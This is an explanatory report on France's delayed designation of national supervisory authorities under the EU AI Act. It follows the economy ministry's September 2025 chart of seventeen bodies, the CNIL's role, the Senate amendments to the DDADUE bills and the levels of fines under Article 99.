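# Who steered France's choice of supervisory authorities under the EU AI Act

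## What did the AI Act require France to decide, and who could decide it?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates AI systems and models and applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans a few practices, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on national authorities for most compliance checks. Every member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. France missed the deadline and, as of December 2026, still has no law that names them.

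The economy ministry led France's choice. Its Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the department for industry and digital policy, published a draft on 9 September 2025 that would divide supervision among seventeen existing bodies. The DGE would coordinate them on strategy, and the DGCCRF, the ministry's directorate for competition, consumer protection and fraud control, would coordinate them on operations. The draft has no legal force until Parliament approves it. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, a note on the research site AI-Regulation.com, the designations were in a November 2025 bill but not in the version that later went to Parliament.

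The next bill came a year later, when the economy minister presented it to the Council of Ministers, the weekly cabinet meeting, on 25 November 2026 (Élysée, *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026*, 2026). It is a "DDADUE" bill, the French name for an omnibus that adapts national law to many EU texts at once. That day, its official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, contained the bill, an explanatory memorandum, an impact study and a legal opinion, but recorded no parliamentary step. In the trade publication actuEL Direction juridique, *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported on 3 December that the bill had 52 articles, covering foreign investment screening and environmental criminal law as well as the AI Act, and that the previous DDADUE bill had still not passed.

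### What Article 70 demands

Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the "notified bodies", the organisations that certify certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority deals with systems already on the market or in use. It can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. It must also accept complaints from any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act.

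The AI Office, part of the European Commission, and not national authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. France's decision therefore mainly concerned AI systems used for particular purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or face recognition.

A state can name one body for everything or a dozen for different sectors. Either way, one market surveillance authority must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and the other states. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a survey of national designations, found only four mentions of single points of contact in the Act and no definition of their tasks. A government can therefore limit the role to handling correspondence or expand it to include coordinating the other authorities.

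The conditions on staff are stricter. *Article 70* (European Commission) requires national authorities to have enough people permanently available who understand AI technologies, data, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. States must review those needs every year and report to the Commission on money and staff, first by 2 August 2025 and then every two years. Few regulators employ people with that whole range of skills. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the French draft would address this with a shared pool of specialists from two state technical bodies, ANSSI for cybersecurity and PEReN for digital platforms.

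The deadline for designating authorities has not moved. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the Act, postpones some obligations but changes only one paragraph of Article 70, on guidance to smaller companies. If a state fails to designate a market surveillance authority in time, the Commission may open an infringement procedure, which can reach the EU's Court of Justice.

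### What the Act settles in advance

Article 74 of the Act limited France's choice by tying several fields to particular kinds of supervisor. Where EU law already regulates a product, such as a medical device or a lift, the authority that supervises the product normally also supervises the AI inside it. If a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the body that supervises the bank or insurer also supervises the system. Both rules are strong defaults, but a state may depart from them if it ensures coordination. In France, the default supervisor for finance is the ACPR, which supervises banks and insurers, and the September 2025 chart by the DGCCRF and DGE (2025) follows that default.

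Article 74(8) sets a stricter rule for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, and for biometric systems used in those fields. A state must choose its data protection authority to supervise these systems, or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing. Under those conditions, the authority must be completely independent, its members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and national law must set out how the state appoints them and for how long.

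No ministry department could pass that test. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, was the obvious candidate for police and border systems, and the draft chooses it for them. Three high courts would supervise the systems that courts use.

The Act still leaves each state to decide who supervises AI in education, in hiring and managing workers, in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and in access to essential services outside finance. Each state also decides whether to create a new agency and which body becomes the single point of contact.

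Data protection authorities wanted many of the supervisory roles that the Act left open. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised states to give them the Article 74(8) uses and to consider them for the remaining high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, especially where a system is likely to affect people's rights over their personal data. The Board made an exception for sectors such as finance where the Act itself prescribes the supervisor. It also argued that the same authorities should serve as single points of contact, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reports. The Board cited the authorities' independence and their experience with related questions. Pinto notes that the CNIL took a similar position.

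Governments followed this advice only in part. Among the fourteen states whose plans Pinto could examine in July 2025, nine had chosen their data protection authority as a market surveillance authority, but only one had made it the contact point. The other five had left it out. The reason given in Germany's draft law was that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights, and that sidelining them would remove supposed barriers to innovation. Germany's national and regional data protection authorities publicly attacked this reasoning and called the result a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". France faced the same choice between a regulator that protects rights and a ministry responsible for the economy. Its draft gives the CNIL a large share of the supervision but keeps coordination inside the ministry.

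### Why a directly applicable law still needs a French statute

An EU regulation binds companies without any national law, so the French Parliament does not have to enact the AI Act. The Conseil d’État's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2025), a legal opinion on the DDADUE bill of 2025, cites settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice under which national rules must stay within what the execution of a regulation strictly requires and must not copy or rephrase it. France therefore needs only a narrow statute that sets out which French body does what, and with which powers.

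Under French public law, a ministerial announcement is not enough to settle the choice of supervisory authorities. Article 34 of the Constitution requires statute to set the rules on civil liberties and criminal penalties, which covers powers to enter a company's premises or seize its files because they intrude on protected rights. An organic law of January 2017 adds that only statute can create an independent authority and fix its responsibilities. A minister can therefore give new responsibilities to a department of the ministry, but not to the CNIL, which is an independent authority.

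The 2025 bill contained such provisions for other EU regulations. It named Arcep, the telecoms regulator, as the authority for the EU's Data Act and set out its powers and a system of sanctions. It also made Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online communication, responsible for the EU's rules on political advertising. For those rules, the government's text would have allowed inspections at journalists' homes, which the Conseil d'État rejected as a threat to the secrecy of their sources. The Conseil also warned that Arcom would need staff and money for the new task. A Senate committee summary of February 2026 describes the naming of authorities for directly applicable EU regulations as a typical part of such a bill (Sénat, 2026).

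The AI Act applies in France even without the statute, so companies must still meet whichever of its obligations already apply. But no French authority has a clear mandate to check them under the Act, and citizens cannot be confident that any body they complain to has the power to act.

### Ministry departments and independent authorities

The DGE and the DGCCRF belong to the economy ministry. Their directors answer to the minister, and the government can replace them when it wishes. The DGE works on industrial and digital policy, including helping French technology companies grow. The DGCCRF is closer to an inspectorate. It checks that industrial and food products meet current standards, pursues misleading advertising, and has investigators across the country, according to *Institutional ecosystem*, an overview by the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence). One can reasonably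 argue for the DGCCRF as a coordinator, since much of the AI Act's method comes from product safety law.

The CNIL and Arcom are separate from the ministries. Parliament created the CNIL through the Data Protection Act of 1978 to oversee how public and private bodies use personal data. Its eighteen members, who include parliamentarians and members of the high courts, take no instructions from the government. Arcom was formed by merging the broadcasting regulator with the online piracy authority, and its remit now includes social networks and search engines.

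The difference between a ministry department and the CNIL matters most when the state uses an AI system, or when a strict decision would hurt a company the government wants to succeed. A minister can set a department's priorities and hear about a sensitive case before it ends. Influence over the CNIL comes through budgets, appointments and new legislation, which are slower and more visible. The Act does not rule out the ministerial model outside the fields of Article 74(8). Ireland's contact point on the European Commission's list, for example, is its Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Article 70 requires all authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but that standard governs how they act and does not require a separate institution.

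Several people and institutions then had a say in the French text. The economy minister presents the bill. The minister for digital affairs, a junior post under the economy minister when the draft came out, speaks for the government on AI. The Conseil d’État, which is both the highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, must examine every government bill before the Council of Ministers does. Its advice does not bind the government, which chose to publish the opinion on the 2026 bill, *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit*. The Conseil also has some stake in the outcome, because it is one of the three high courts that would supervise judicial AI under the 2025 draft.

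Parliament makes the final decision. Its two chambers, the Senate and the National Assembly, can amend the designations within the limits set by Article 74. If they cannot agree on a text, the government may ask the Assembly to decide alone. The ministry could therefore choose the initial proposal and the timing, which gave it considerable influence over a technical subject in a very long bill, but it could not complete the designation by itself.

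### How far other states had got

Most member states, including France, missed the deadline for designating their authorities. On 23 July 2025, ten days before it, 21 of the 27 had not yet put an implementing bill before their parliaments, and 13, including France, had not announced their authorities, by Pinto's count. Only Denmark and Lithuania completed the legal designation on time. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania had bills in parliament, although Romania's did not deal with the authorities. Some countries were delayed by an election or a slow legislature. In France, Pinto writes, the cause was reportedly the difficulty of dividing powers between the authorities. The Commission cited late designations among the problems behind its omnibus proposal of November 2025 (the Sénat holds the French text). In April 2026 the Commission's list showed a contact point for eight states, three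 of which were still awaiting a final national decision, and none for France. The list was an imperfect guide, since it also showed none for Denmark, which had completed its designation on time. Germany had no contact point listed in April either, but had one by July 2026, which is described in *Single Point of Contact* on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency.

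## Who drew up the September 2025 plan, and how does it divide the work?

Two directorates of the economy ministry, the DGE and the DGCCRF, produced the September 2025 plan, a chart that gives the coordinating roles to those same directorates. Thomas Courbe headed the DGE at the time, and Sarah Lacoche headed the DGCCRF. No official's name appears on the chart, so an outsider can't trace it to anyone in particular within the directorates.

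The DGE and the DGCCRF both had people working on AI. The DGE has a department for the digital economy and a project director for AI, Alexis Bacot. The organisation chart in its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) also includes the coordinator of the national AI strategy. The DGCCRF set up a "Data-AI" unit under Marion Loustric. The unit's tasks include monitoring compliance with the AI Act in France, according to the DGCCRF's *Rapport d'activité 2025*.

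There is little public record of how the two directorates consulted the other bodies on the chart, but the choice was probably never theirs alone. In March 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, de Mercey and Ravier (2023) noted in *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique* that the choice of authorities for the new EU digital laws had gone to interministerial arbitration, which settles competing claims between ministries. Both were senior engineers at an advisory council of the economy ministry, writing for the economy and digital ministers. They also proposed a standing network of digital regulators, and the DGE began work on one in February 2025. The first-year work that the DGE reports from the network concerned the protection of minors online, so there is no sign that the AI chart was negotiated there.

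Much of the 2025 plan is already recognisable in the 2023 report. De Mercey and Ravier found that no French body had all the skills the Act would require, from data processing to the security of AI systems, so there was no natural lead regulator. They thought supervision would work only if sector regulators took on AI themselves. But they thought this risked "extreme" fragmentation, and wanted a single entry point that would at least inform companies and direct them to the right office. They raised the possibility of a new authority or a forum of existing regulators, although their mandate did not include proposing new bodies.

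They also warned that France's way of assigning new digital powers had reached its limits. Each power had gone to whichever existing body was closest to the subject, or to whichever won the struggle for it. The 2025 plan nevertheless keeps this method and adds a coordinator. The DGE's stated reason for the division, which Bossi Malafosse (2025) quotes in *AI Regulation* from the ministry's website, is that the bodies with "sectoral competence or relevance" should supervise AI systems.

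### The two coordinators

The DGE would handle "strategic coordination" and represent France on the AI Board, where the member states meet, but it would not supervise any AI systems itself. Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) explains that the Board and the Commission's AI Office are meant to ensure that the Act is applied uniformly across the EU. The DGE also houses the liaison office that EU product safety law requires each state to have.

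The DGCCRF would handle "operational coordination", serve as the single point of contact, and represent the French market surveillance authorities in the Board's subgroup for such authorities. Unlike the DGE, it would also be a supervisor, with one of the largest shares of the work. In an interview in the DGCCRF's report, Loustric said that for its investigators this means checking documentation, working out which legal category a system belongs to, and analysing its risks. She used the conditional for the national roles, which Parliament had not approved.

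The chart does not define "strategic" or "operational". Presumably the DGE would speak for France when the Board debates how to interpret the Act, and the DGCCRF would step in when a complaint reaches the wrong office or two authorities open the same case. The chart gives neither the power to overrule another authority, and neither could instruct the CNIL or Arcom without undermining their independence.

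### The chart, category by category

The chart has 34 rows, each for one kind of AI system or practice, in four categories. It covers market surveillance only and names no notifying authority. Seventeen bodies appear as supervisors, and three of them account for most of the work. *EU AI Act Implementation* counts 15 use cases for the CNIL, 14 for the DGCCRF and 7 for Arcom, and the rows of the DGE's chart add up to the same totals:

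| Category | Rows | CNIL | DGCCRF | Arcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

Because several bodies can share a row, the three columns do not add up to the number of rows.

The CNIL alone would police five of the prohibited practices: predicting whether a person will commit a crime, building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education, sorting people by race or political opinion from biometric data, and live biometric identification for law enforcement. It would police the ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, with the DGCCRF. The DGCCRF and Arcom would jointly police the bans on manipulative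 techniques and on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or poverty.

Those two would also share oversight of most of the transparency duties: telling people they are talking to a machine, marking AI-generated content, and disclosing deepfakes. Arcom alone would check AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The CNIL would make sure people know when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits.

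The CNIL's largest role is in Annex III, where it would supervise at least part of every area except critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure would go to the senior defence and security officials of two ministries, one for the economy and the other for territorial planning and ecological transition. The CNIL would be the sole supervisor for biometrics, employment, law enforcement and border control. It would also supervise education, except vocational training, which would go to the DGCCRF, and essential services, except financial institutions, which would go to the ACPR. The Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes would supervise AI that judicial authorities use, and the CNIL would supervise the remaining systems in that field. The CNIL and Arcom would share supervision of AI used in democratic processes, such as elections.

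For the regulated products listed in Annex I, by contrast, the chart mostly follows existing product supervision, and much of the work falls to offices that few people associate with AI. The maritime affairs directorate would supervise AI in pleasure boats, the housing directorate AI in lifts, and the transport directorate AI in cable cars. The DGCCRF alone would supervise AI in toys. It would share medical devices with the medicines agency ANSM, radio equipment with the frequencies agency ANFR, pressure equipment with the environment ministry's risk prevention directorate, and machinery and protective equipment with the labour directorate and the agriculture ministry.

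On the chart, the shared rows for education, essential services and justice include a stated boundary between the authorities' responsibilities, while those for manipulation, deepfakes and machinery only list the authorities' names. The CNIL is alone in ten of its fifteen rows, Arcom in one of its seven, and the DGCCRF in one of its fourteen, or two if vocational training counts as its own.

### Three systems on the chart

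Suppose a call centre buys software that infers from employees' voices whether they are angry or bored. The Act bans this at work except for medical or safety reasons, and the CNIL alone would enforce the ban. If the employer argued successfully that the safety exception applied, the software would count as a high-risk biometric system, and the employer would have to inform staff about it. The CNIL would supervise both the system and the duty to inform, so it would be the responsible authority whether or not the exception applied.

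A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would answer to the ACPR, which already supervises it. The chart gives the ACPR "financial services by financial institutions", so the choice of regulator depends on who provides the service as well as on what the software does. A company that checks its customers' creditworthiness but is not a financial institution would probably answer to the CNIL, as would a bank that used AI to sort job applications. The CNIL would also still enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, on the personal data behind the bank's credit scores.

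The third case, a hypothetical companion chatbot that plays on users' loneliness to sell them ever more expensive subscriptions, is harder. The DGCCRF and Arcom would both be responsible if its methods amounted to manipulation under Article 5, if it exploited the age of teenage users, or if it hid the fact that it was a machine. The product falls within both their fields, since the DGCCRF knows misleading sales practices and Arcom knows online platforms and their content. The chart has no rule on which of them opens the investigation, or on what happens if one wants a fine and the other a warning.

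The CNIL, Arcom and the DGCCRF have already signed an agreement on applying the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act consistently, including to deceptive interfaces, as the CNIL's president told deputies in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026). The DGCCRF describes a working group in which the three exchange expertise and possible cases. A manipulative chatbot is close to what that group already handles. But the agreement was made for other laws, so someone would have to extend it to the AI Act.

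### What the CNIL obtained

In 2024, Europe's data protection authorities asked to have a wide role in supervising high-risk AI and to serve as the single point of contact. The CNIL had taken a similar position, and on supervision it got most of what it could have hoped for. The government could have assigned employment, education and non-financial essential services to other authorities, but under the chart the CNIL supervises nearly all of these, along with most of the prohibited practices.

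The CNIL would supervise more kinds of AI use than any other French body, but two ministry directorates would coordinate the work at home and represent France in Brussels. The CNIL did not get the role of single contact point or either of the French seats in the Board's structures. Luxembourg, by contrast, made its data protection authority the single contact point, according to Clyde & Co.

Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, discussed the plan before the National Assembly's law committee on 17 December 2025, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025) records the exchange. Guillaume Kasbarian, a deputy in the pro-Macron group Ensemble pour la République, observed that the draft involved some twenty entities and asked who would do what. Denis replied that the complexity was unsurprising because the Act regulates products, and medicines and toys each have their own regulator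 too. She did not ask for a single regulator. She expected the CNIL to be the authority for most high-risk sectors, alone or with others, and gave as one example sharing work-related subjects with the DGCCRF. This differs slightly from the plan's chart, which gives the CNIL sole responsibility for employment and assigns vocational training to the DGCCRF, so companies could reasonably find the boundary unclear.

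In arguing for the CNIL, she said it was ready to act as a trusted third party. Many people worry about what AI will do to their jobs and privacy, she said, and suitable regulation is the best way to get the technology accepted. She rejected the idea that regulation explains Europe's lag in AI, pointing out that most of the rules did not yet apply and that Europe has only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 50% for the United States.

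Denis told the deputies that without more resources, the CNIL could not fully meet what companies, public bodies and citizens expected of it. Its budget had been flat between 2024 and 2025 and its staff had barely grown, while several EU laws had added to its duties. It received almost 18,000 complaints in 2024, compared with about 7,000 a year before the GDPR, and the number rose by another 28% in 2025. This is probably the most serious practical weakness in the plan, because the CNIL has the longest list of AI uses to supervise and says it lacks the means for the work it already has.

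The Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a separate, weaker role. In its 2024 text, Article 77 required each state to publish a list of them by 2 November 2024, well before the deadline for supervisors. A listed body may obtain the documentation of a high-risk system under Annex III when its mandate requires it and, if the documentation is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. Being listed does not allow a body to order a withdrawal or impose a fine under the Act, so a body left off the September chart could not gain those powers through the Article 77 list.

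### Is seventeen too many?

The simplest objection to the plan is that it involves too many authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation* calls the arrangement complex and warns that the authorities could duplicate work unless they divide their tasks clearly. It also gives the main reply, that the plan creates no new body and most companies would deal with a regulator they already know. This reply is convincing for regulated products. A maker of medical devices, for example, already deals with both ANSM and the DGCCRF. Their work overlaps, but they updated their cooperation agreement in 2025 and have jointly monitored products such as fertility-tracking apps.

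It is weaker for software companies, because the developer of a general chatbot or an image generator may have no usual regulator. These are also the products for which the chart most often lists the DGCCRF and Arcom together. These few rows matter more than the total of seventeen, because the maritime directorate's place on the chart makes no difference to a lift manufacturer.

The obvious alternative is the GDPR's model of one national authority for the whole law. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, considers GDPR enforcement relatively effective, but says two conditions helped. The CNIL had supervised the same field since the 1995 data protection directive, and until the digital laws of 2022 to 2024 it did not have to weigh personal data against interests such as competition or copyright. The AI Act applies to fields as varied as machinery, credit and elections, and no single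 French body has comparable experience across them. Other governments drew similar conclusions. The draft plans Pinto compared in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* generally centralised the notifying authorities but split market surveillance among several bodies.

A stronger version of the objection is that the chart names a coordinator but doesn't say how the authorities should work together. In 2023 de Mercey and Ravier described cooperation between French regulators on their core work as embryonic. They recommended writing duties to cooperate into law, requiring one authority to consult another where their powers compete, and giving companies a procedure for raising conflicts between laws that different authorities enforce. The chart includes none of these measures. Goodwin calls the plan pragmatic but says its success depends on coordination and on how quickly the authorities acquire AI skills.

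Under the plan, a shared pool of cybersecurity and digital experts from ANSSI and PEReN would help the authorities check whether AI systems comply. This would help a small office that supervises lifts, for example, which could hardly recruit its own machine learning specialists. Both bodies also belong to INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security launched in early 2025, whose tasks include supporting regulators. But seventeen authorities would have to share the same experts, and the chart gives no staff numbers or order of priority. De Mercey and Ravier had already recommended a larger PEReN and a priority rule for regulators' most important requests, before the AI Act added to the demand.

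The experts' institutional position also bears on the last objection, that a ministry charged with promoting industry should not coordinate supervision. PEReN appears in the DGE's own organisation chart, and the DGE runs INESIA jointly with the government's defence and security secretariat. The DGE describes its mission as policy for the development of businesses. In 2025 it helped prepare the economic side of the Paris AI summit, where companies announced €109 billion of investment, and it launched "Osez l'IA" ("Dare AI"), a plan to spread AI to all firms. It presents the AI Act as a strategic asset that builds trust in products developed in Europe. That industrial policy view is not improper, but the law also protects people from employers, the police and lenders.

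The plan has a reasonable defence. De Mercey and Ravier argued that supervision may need to be independent, but that elected government should set its main objectives. The plan more or less follows that line, since the DGE would hold no case files and the CNIL would decide its own cases. The DGCCRF is also an active regulator. In 2025 it inspected almost 58,000 premises and websites and imposed more than €200 million in fines and settlements, including about €41 million from the fashion platform Shein. But no French minister was trying to build up Shein, a foreign company. A harder test would be a manipulation case against a French AI company that the DGE was supporting at the same time. Arcom, an independent authority, would share that case, which is one advantage of the overlap.

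## Which bill carries the designation and the fines, and who handled it?

As of December 2026, two unfinished bills, the 2025 and 2026 DDADUE bills, contain provisions on the AI Act. The government tried to restore the designations to the 2025 bill by amendment in February 2026. Neither bill has yet given a French authority the power to impose the fines in Article 99 of the Act.

### The simplification bill

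Parliament first dealt with a related issue in early 2025, in a bill on simplifying economic life. Article 23 required the CNIL to consider innovation in all its work, and the Senate had added passages specifically about AI. In the National Assembly, the deputies Jean Terlier and Éric Bothorel (2025) proposed deleting part of the Senate's addition to restore the government's original wording, in *Amendement n° CS224*. The committee adopted their amendment, dated 19 March 2025.

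They mainly argued that it was premature to legislate on the CNIL alone, because the AI Act already defined part of its role and a law would have to set out the powers of all the authorities by 2 August 2025. They also thought the AI passages were redundant and feared that singling out AI would favour it over other technologies. The Senate's phrase "respectful innovation" was undefined, which they said would create legal uncertainty.

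This was a reasonable position in March 2025, but it depended on a second law passing within five months. The simplification bill would probably have been a slow route anyway. According to the Assemblée nationale, it grew from 28 articles to more than a hundred by the time it left the Assembly, and the two chambers still disagreed on over 130 when a joint committee took it up.

### How the designations left the 2025 bill

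The ministry was already preparing the second law when the DGE published its chart. Arcep's *Avis n° 2025-1765* (2025), an opinion on several measures in the draft DDADUE bill, is dated 4 September 2025, five days before the chart. The draft contained the AI Act designations, but the government removed them before tabling the bill on 10 November, the date given in the Sénat's *PJL « DDADUE »* (2026).

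*EU AI Act Implementation* cites a report by Contexte, a French political news outlet, as its source for the removal. The headline translates as "Pressed by transposition deadlines, France will finish regulating AI later". The note does not name the minister or official who made the decision.

The AI Act's own deadline had passed three months earlier, but the government also had a long backlog of other EU texts. Jean-François Rapin, who chairs the Senate's European affairs committee, said in February 2026 that sixty adopted EU texts still needed French measures and were not in the bill. Twelve of them were already overdue, and France faced about a hundred infringement procedures. The EU treaties also let the Commission seek a financial penalty the first time it takes a state to court for failing to report how it has transposed a directive. The Commission cannot do this when a state fails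 to name an authority under a regulation. The ministry therefore had a reason to put the directives first, although there is no public evidence that it reasoned this way.

Two provisions on the AI Act stayed in the bill. Article 24 stated that AI systems are subject to the Act, which was already true. Its use was procedural, because the French Constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link to the bill, and Article 24 supplied one. Article 63, on the supervision of work equipment, authorised inspectors to record breaches of the AI Act and set a fine of €50,000 for refusing to give supervisors the information they need. Pascale Gruny, who reported on it for the Senate's social affairs committee, told the minister that these provisions worried employers and asked him to reassure them.

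### The Senate asks for the designations back

The Senate's economic affairs committee, chaired by Dominique Estrosi Sassone, had three rapporteurs for the bill. Daniel Gremillet covered energy, and Laurent Duplomb covered mainly agriculture and fisheries. Marie-Lise Housseau, a centrist senator from the Tarn, covered the digital articles, so she became the main parliamentarian handling the AI Act provisions.

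Housseau objected in committee that Article 24 was only a "legislative hook". The committee's summary of 4 February, the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), called it "indispensable" for the full Senate to debate how the government would divide powers between Arcom, the CNIL, the DGE and the DGCCRF. The government responded with thirteen amendments, which Sébastien Martin, the junior minister for industry, presented at the 17 February sitting, recorded in the Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026). Housseau told the chamber that the AI Act could not be implemented in France until the authorities were designated. She described the government's system as complex but coherent.

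The Senate adopted amendment 444, which adds rules on cooperation to a 2004 law on the digital economy. Under it, the authorities can draw on the experts at PEReN and ANSSI and must report certain breaches to the notifying authorities. Housseau supported the amendment because authorities that share information can avoid punishing a company twice for the same facts. It goes further than the September 2025 plan, which named coordinators without any procedure for cooperation. But Martin said the amendment left coordination itself to rules below the level of statute, so the law could pass without settling who leads a shared case.

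Under Amendment 440, the government would complete the work by ordinance, with ministers writing the rules themselves within six months of the law's promulgation. As proposed, the ordinance covered regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing AI systems), the overseas territories and the powers of bodies that protect fundamental rights. Housseau accepted the first two but insisted that the rights bodies' powers belonged in statute. The Senate agreed and removed them from the ordinance. Housseau told the government to reintroduce that part as amendments in the National Assembly.

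### Which body would do what

The other eleven amendments assigned AI systems to particular bodies. This table gives the powers as Martin and Housseau described them in the debate:

| Amendment | Body | Field | Power described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 442 | CNIL | Its own field | Inspect and sanction |
| 439 | Arcom | Its own field | Inspect and sanction |
| 437 | ACPR | Creditworthiness, risk and pricing for individuals at financial institutions | Inspect |
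| 448 | ANSM | Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics | Inspect |
| 446 | DGCCRF and maritime affairs directorate | Toys and vocational training; boats | Record breaches |
| 445 | Environmental inspectors | Explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, gas appliances | Record breaches |
| 449 | Maritime affairs and transport directorates | Cable installations and pleasure craft | Record breaches |
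| 447 | Housing directorate | Lifts | Supervise |
| 441 | Senior defence and security officials of two ministries | Critical infrastructure | Supervise |
| 443 | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation, Cour des comptes | AI used in judicial work | Supervise |
| 438 | No body named in the debate | Radio equipment | Market surveillance |

Martin mentioned sanctions only for the CNIL and Arcom. For most of the ministry bodies, he spoke of authorising staff to record breaches, a step that comes before imposing a fine. These bodies may still be able to fine companies, since several of the amendments changed existing codes that have their own penalties.

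The division largely followed the September 2025 plan. The rapporteurs proposed one substantial change, to make Arcom solely responsible for the transparency duties that it mostly shared with the DGCCRF in the chart. A chatbot that hid that it was a machine would then have one supervisor instead of two. Martin neither supported nor opposed the change.

He did oppose another of their proposals, which would have required the CNIL, when consulting Arcom, to share the relevant material even if it was confidential. He said amendment 444 already covered such exchanges and offered to work on the text before the Assembly's debate. Housseau replied that Arcom had told the rapporteurs it could not otherwise give an informed opinion.

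### What the senators objected to

The Green senator Thomas Dossus criticized the number of authorities and asked whether France should have created a dedicated AI regulator. As a compromise, he proposed five existing bodies: the CNIL for personal data, the DGCCRF for consumers, Arcom for content and platforms, Arcep for infrastructure and digital services, and the DGE for the use of AI in business. He withdrew the amendment but warned that sector-by-sector supervision would soon reach its limits.

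Dossus's list is easier to understand than the government's, but it has a serious drawback. It would have made the DGE, the department that promotes French industry, the regulator of business AI, whereas under the September plan the DGE supervises no AI systems. His list of five bodies also left out the ACPR and the medicines agency, the Act's default supervisors in their sectors.

Alexandre Basquin, of the Communist group, was more concerned with what AI does inside public services. He wanted the law to state that AI cannot become a decision-making authority, because software already influences who receives benefits and who faces an inspection. Housseau answered that Article 14 of the Act already requires human oversight. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and is narrower than the rule Basquin wanted. The Senate rejected his amendment, as well as his clause to stop the Act from weakening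 French protections for civil liberties and personal data.

Several senators who accepted the government's plan still disliked how the government had presented it. Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator who is also a member of the CNIL, regretted seeing the proposal so late and said she would have liked a thorough discussion of it, including at the CNIL. She asked what resources the CNIL and the other authorities would get, and wanted assurances that the amendments took account of the changes then under discussion in the AI omnibus. Vincent Louault, of the Independents group, said he would vote for the amendments as a "good soldier" but called the method "an uncontrolled skid".

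These complaints had merit, because a government bill comes with an impact study and an opinion from the Conseil d'État, but a government amendment needs neither. The government removed the designations in the autumn, then reintroduced them as amendments and asked senators to vote on the most complicated part of French AI supervision without either document. The Socialist senator Michaël Weber counted 73 late government amendments across the whole bill that had neither.

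Housseau recommended adopting at least seven of the eleven amendments that assigned powers. The Senate passed the bill on 18 February 2026. If the senators followed all her advice, the text that went to the National Assembly contained most of the September chart. The government had chosen the accelerated procedure, which normally requires only one reading in each chamber, but the bill was still unfinished more than nine months later.

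### The 2026 bill

The bill of November 2026 gives the government a second route. The minister responsible for the economy, finance, and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty presented it, according to the Élysée. The bill is shorter than its predecessor, which had about 70 articles, and its title no longer mentions the environment, information, transport, agriculture or fisheries.

This time the AI articles were in the bill from the start, with an impact study and a Conseil d'État opinion, rather than being added in Parliament as late amendments. The new bill also came after the AI omnibus, so the government could take the amended Act into account when drafting it. That would answer Morin-Desailly's objection and may be why the government started again.

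The summary in actuEL Direction juridique does not name the authorities, so it is unclear whether the new articles restore the September 2025 plan, keep the Senate's changes or divide responsibilities another way. Checking the text could also show whether Arcom alone supervises the transparency duties, and which bodies can impose fines themselves and which can only record breaches.

Vie publique's official file listed no chamber or rapporteur on 25 November. Duplomb, Gremillet and Housseau were rapporteurs for the 2025 bill, but those appointments do not carry over to a new bill. Because both bills are unfinished, Parliament may also have to decide which should contain the designations, to avoid passing two conflicting versions.

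### How large the fines can be

Article 99 of the Act sets three levels of maximum fine. For most companies, the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, while for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is the lower of the two. JSS's *AI Act* (2026), an interview in a French legal journal, confirms that the highest fixed sum was still €35 million in August 2026.

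Suppose a call-centre group with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion uses banned software to read its employees' emotions. The maximum fine is €140 million, because seven percent of its turnover is more than €35 million. If the software's developer is a start-up with a turnover of €4 million, the lower figure applies, so its maximum fine is seven percent of turnover, or €280,000.

| Breach | Limit in Article 99 | Group with €2 billion turnover | Start-up with €4 million turnover |
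|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €280,000 |
| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €120,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €40,000 |

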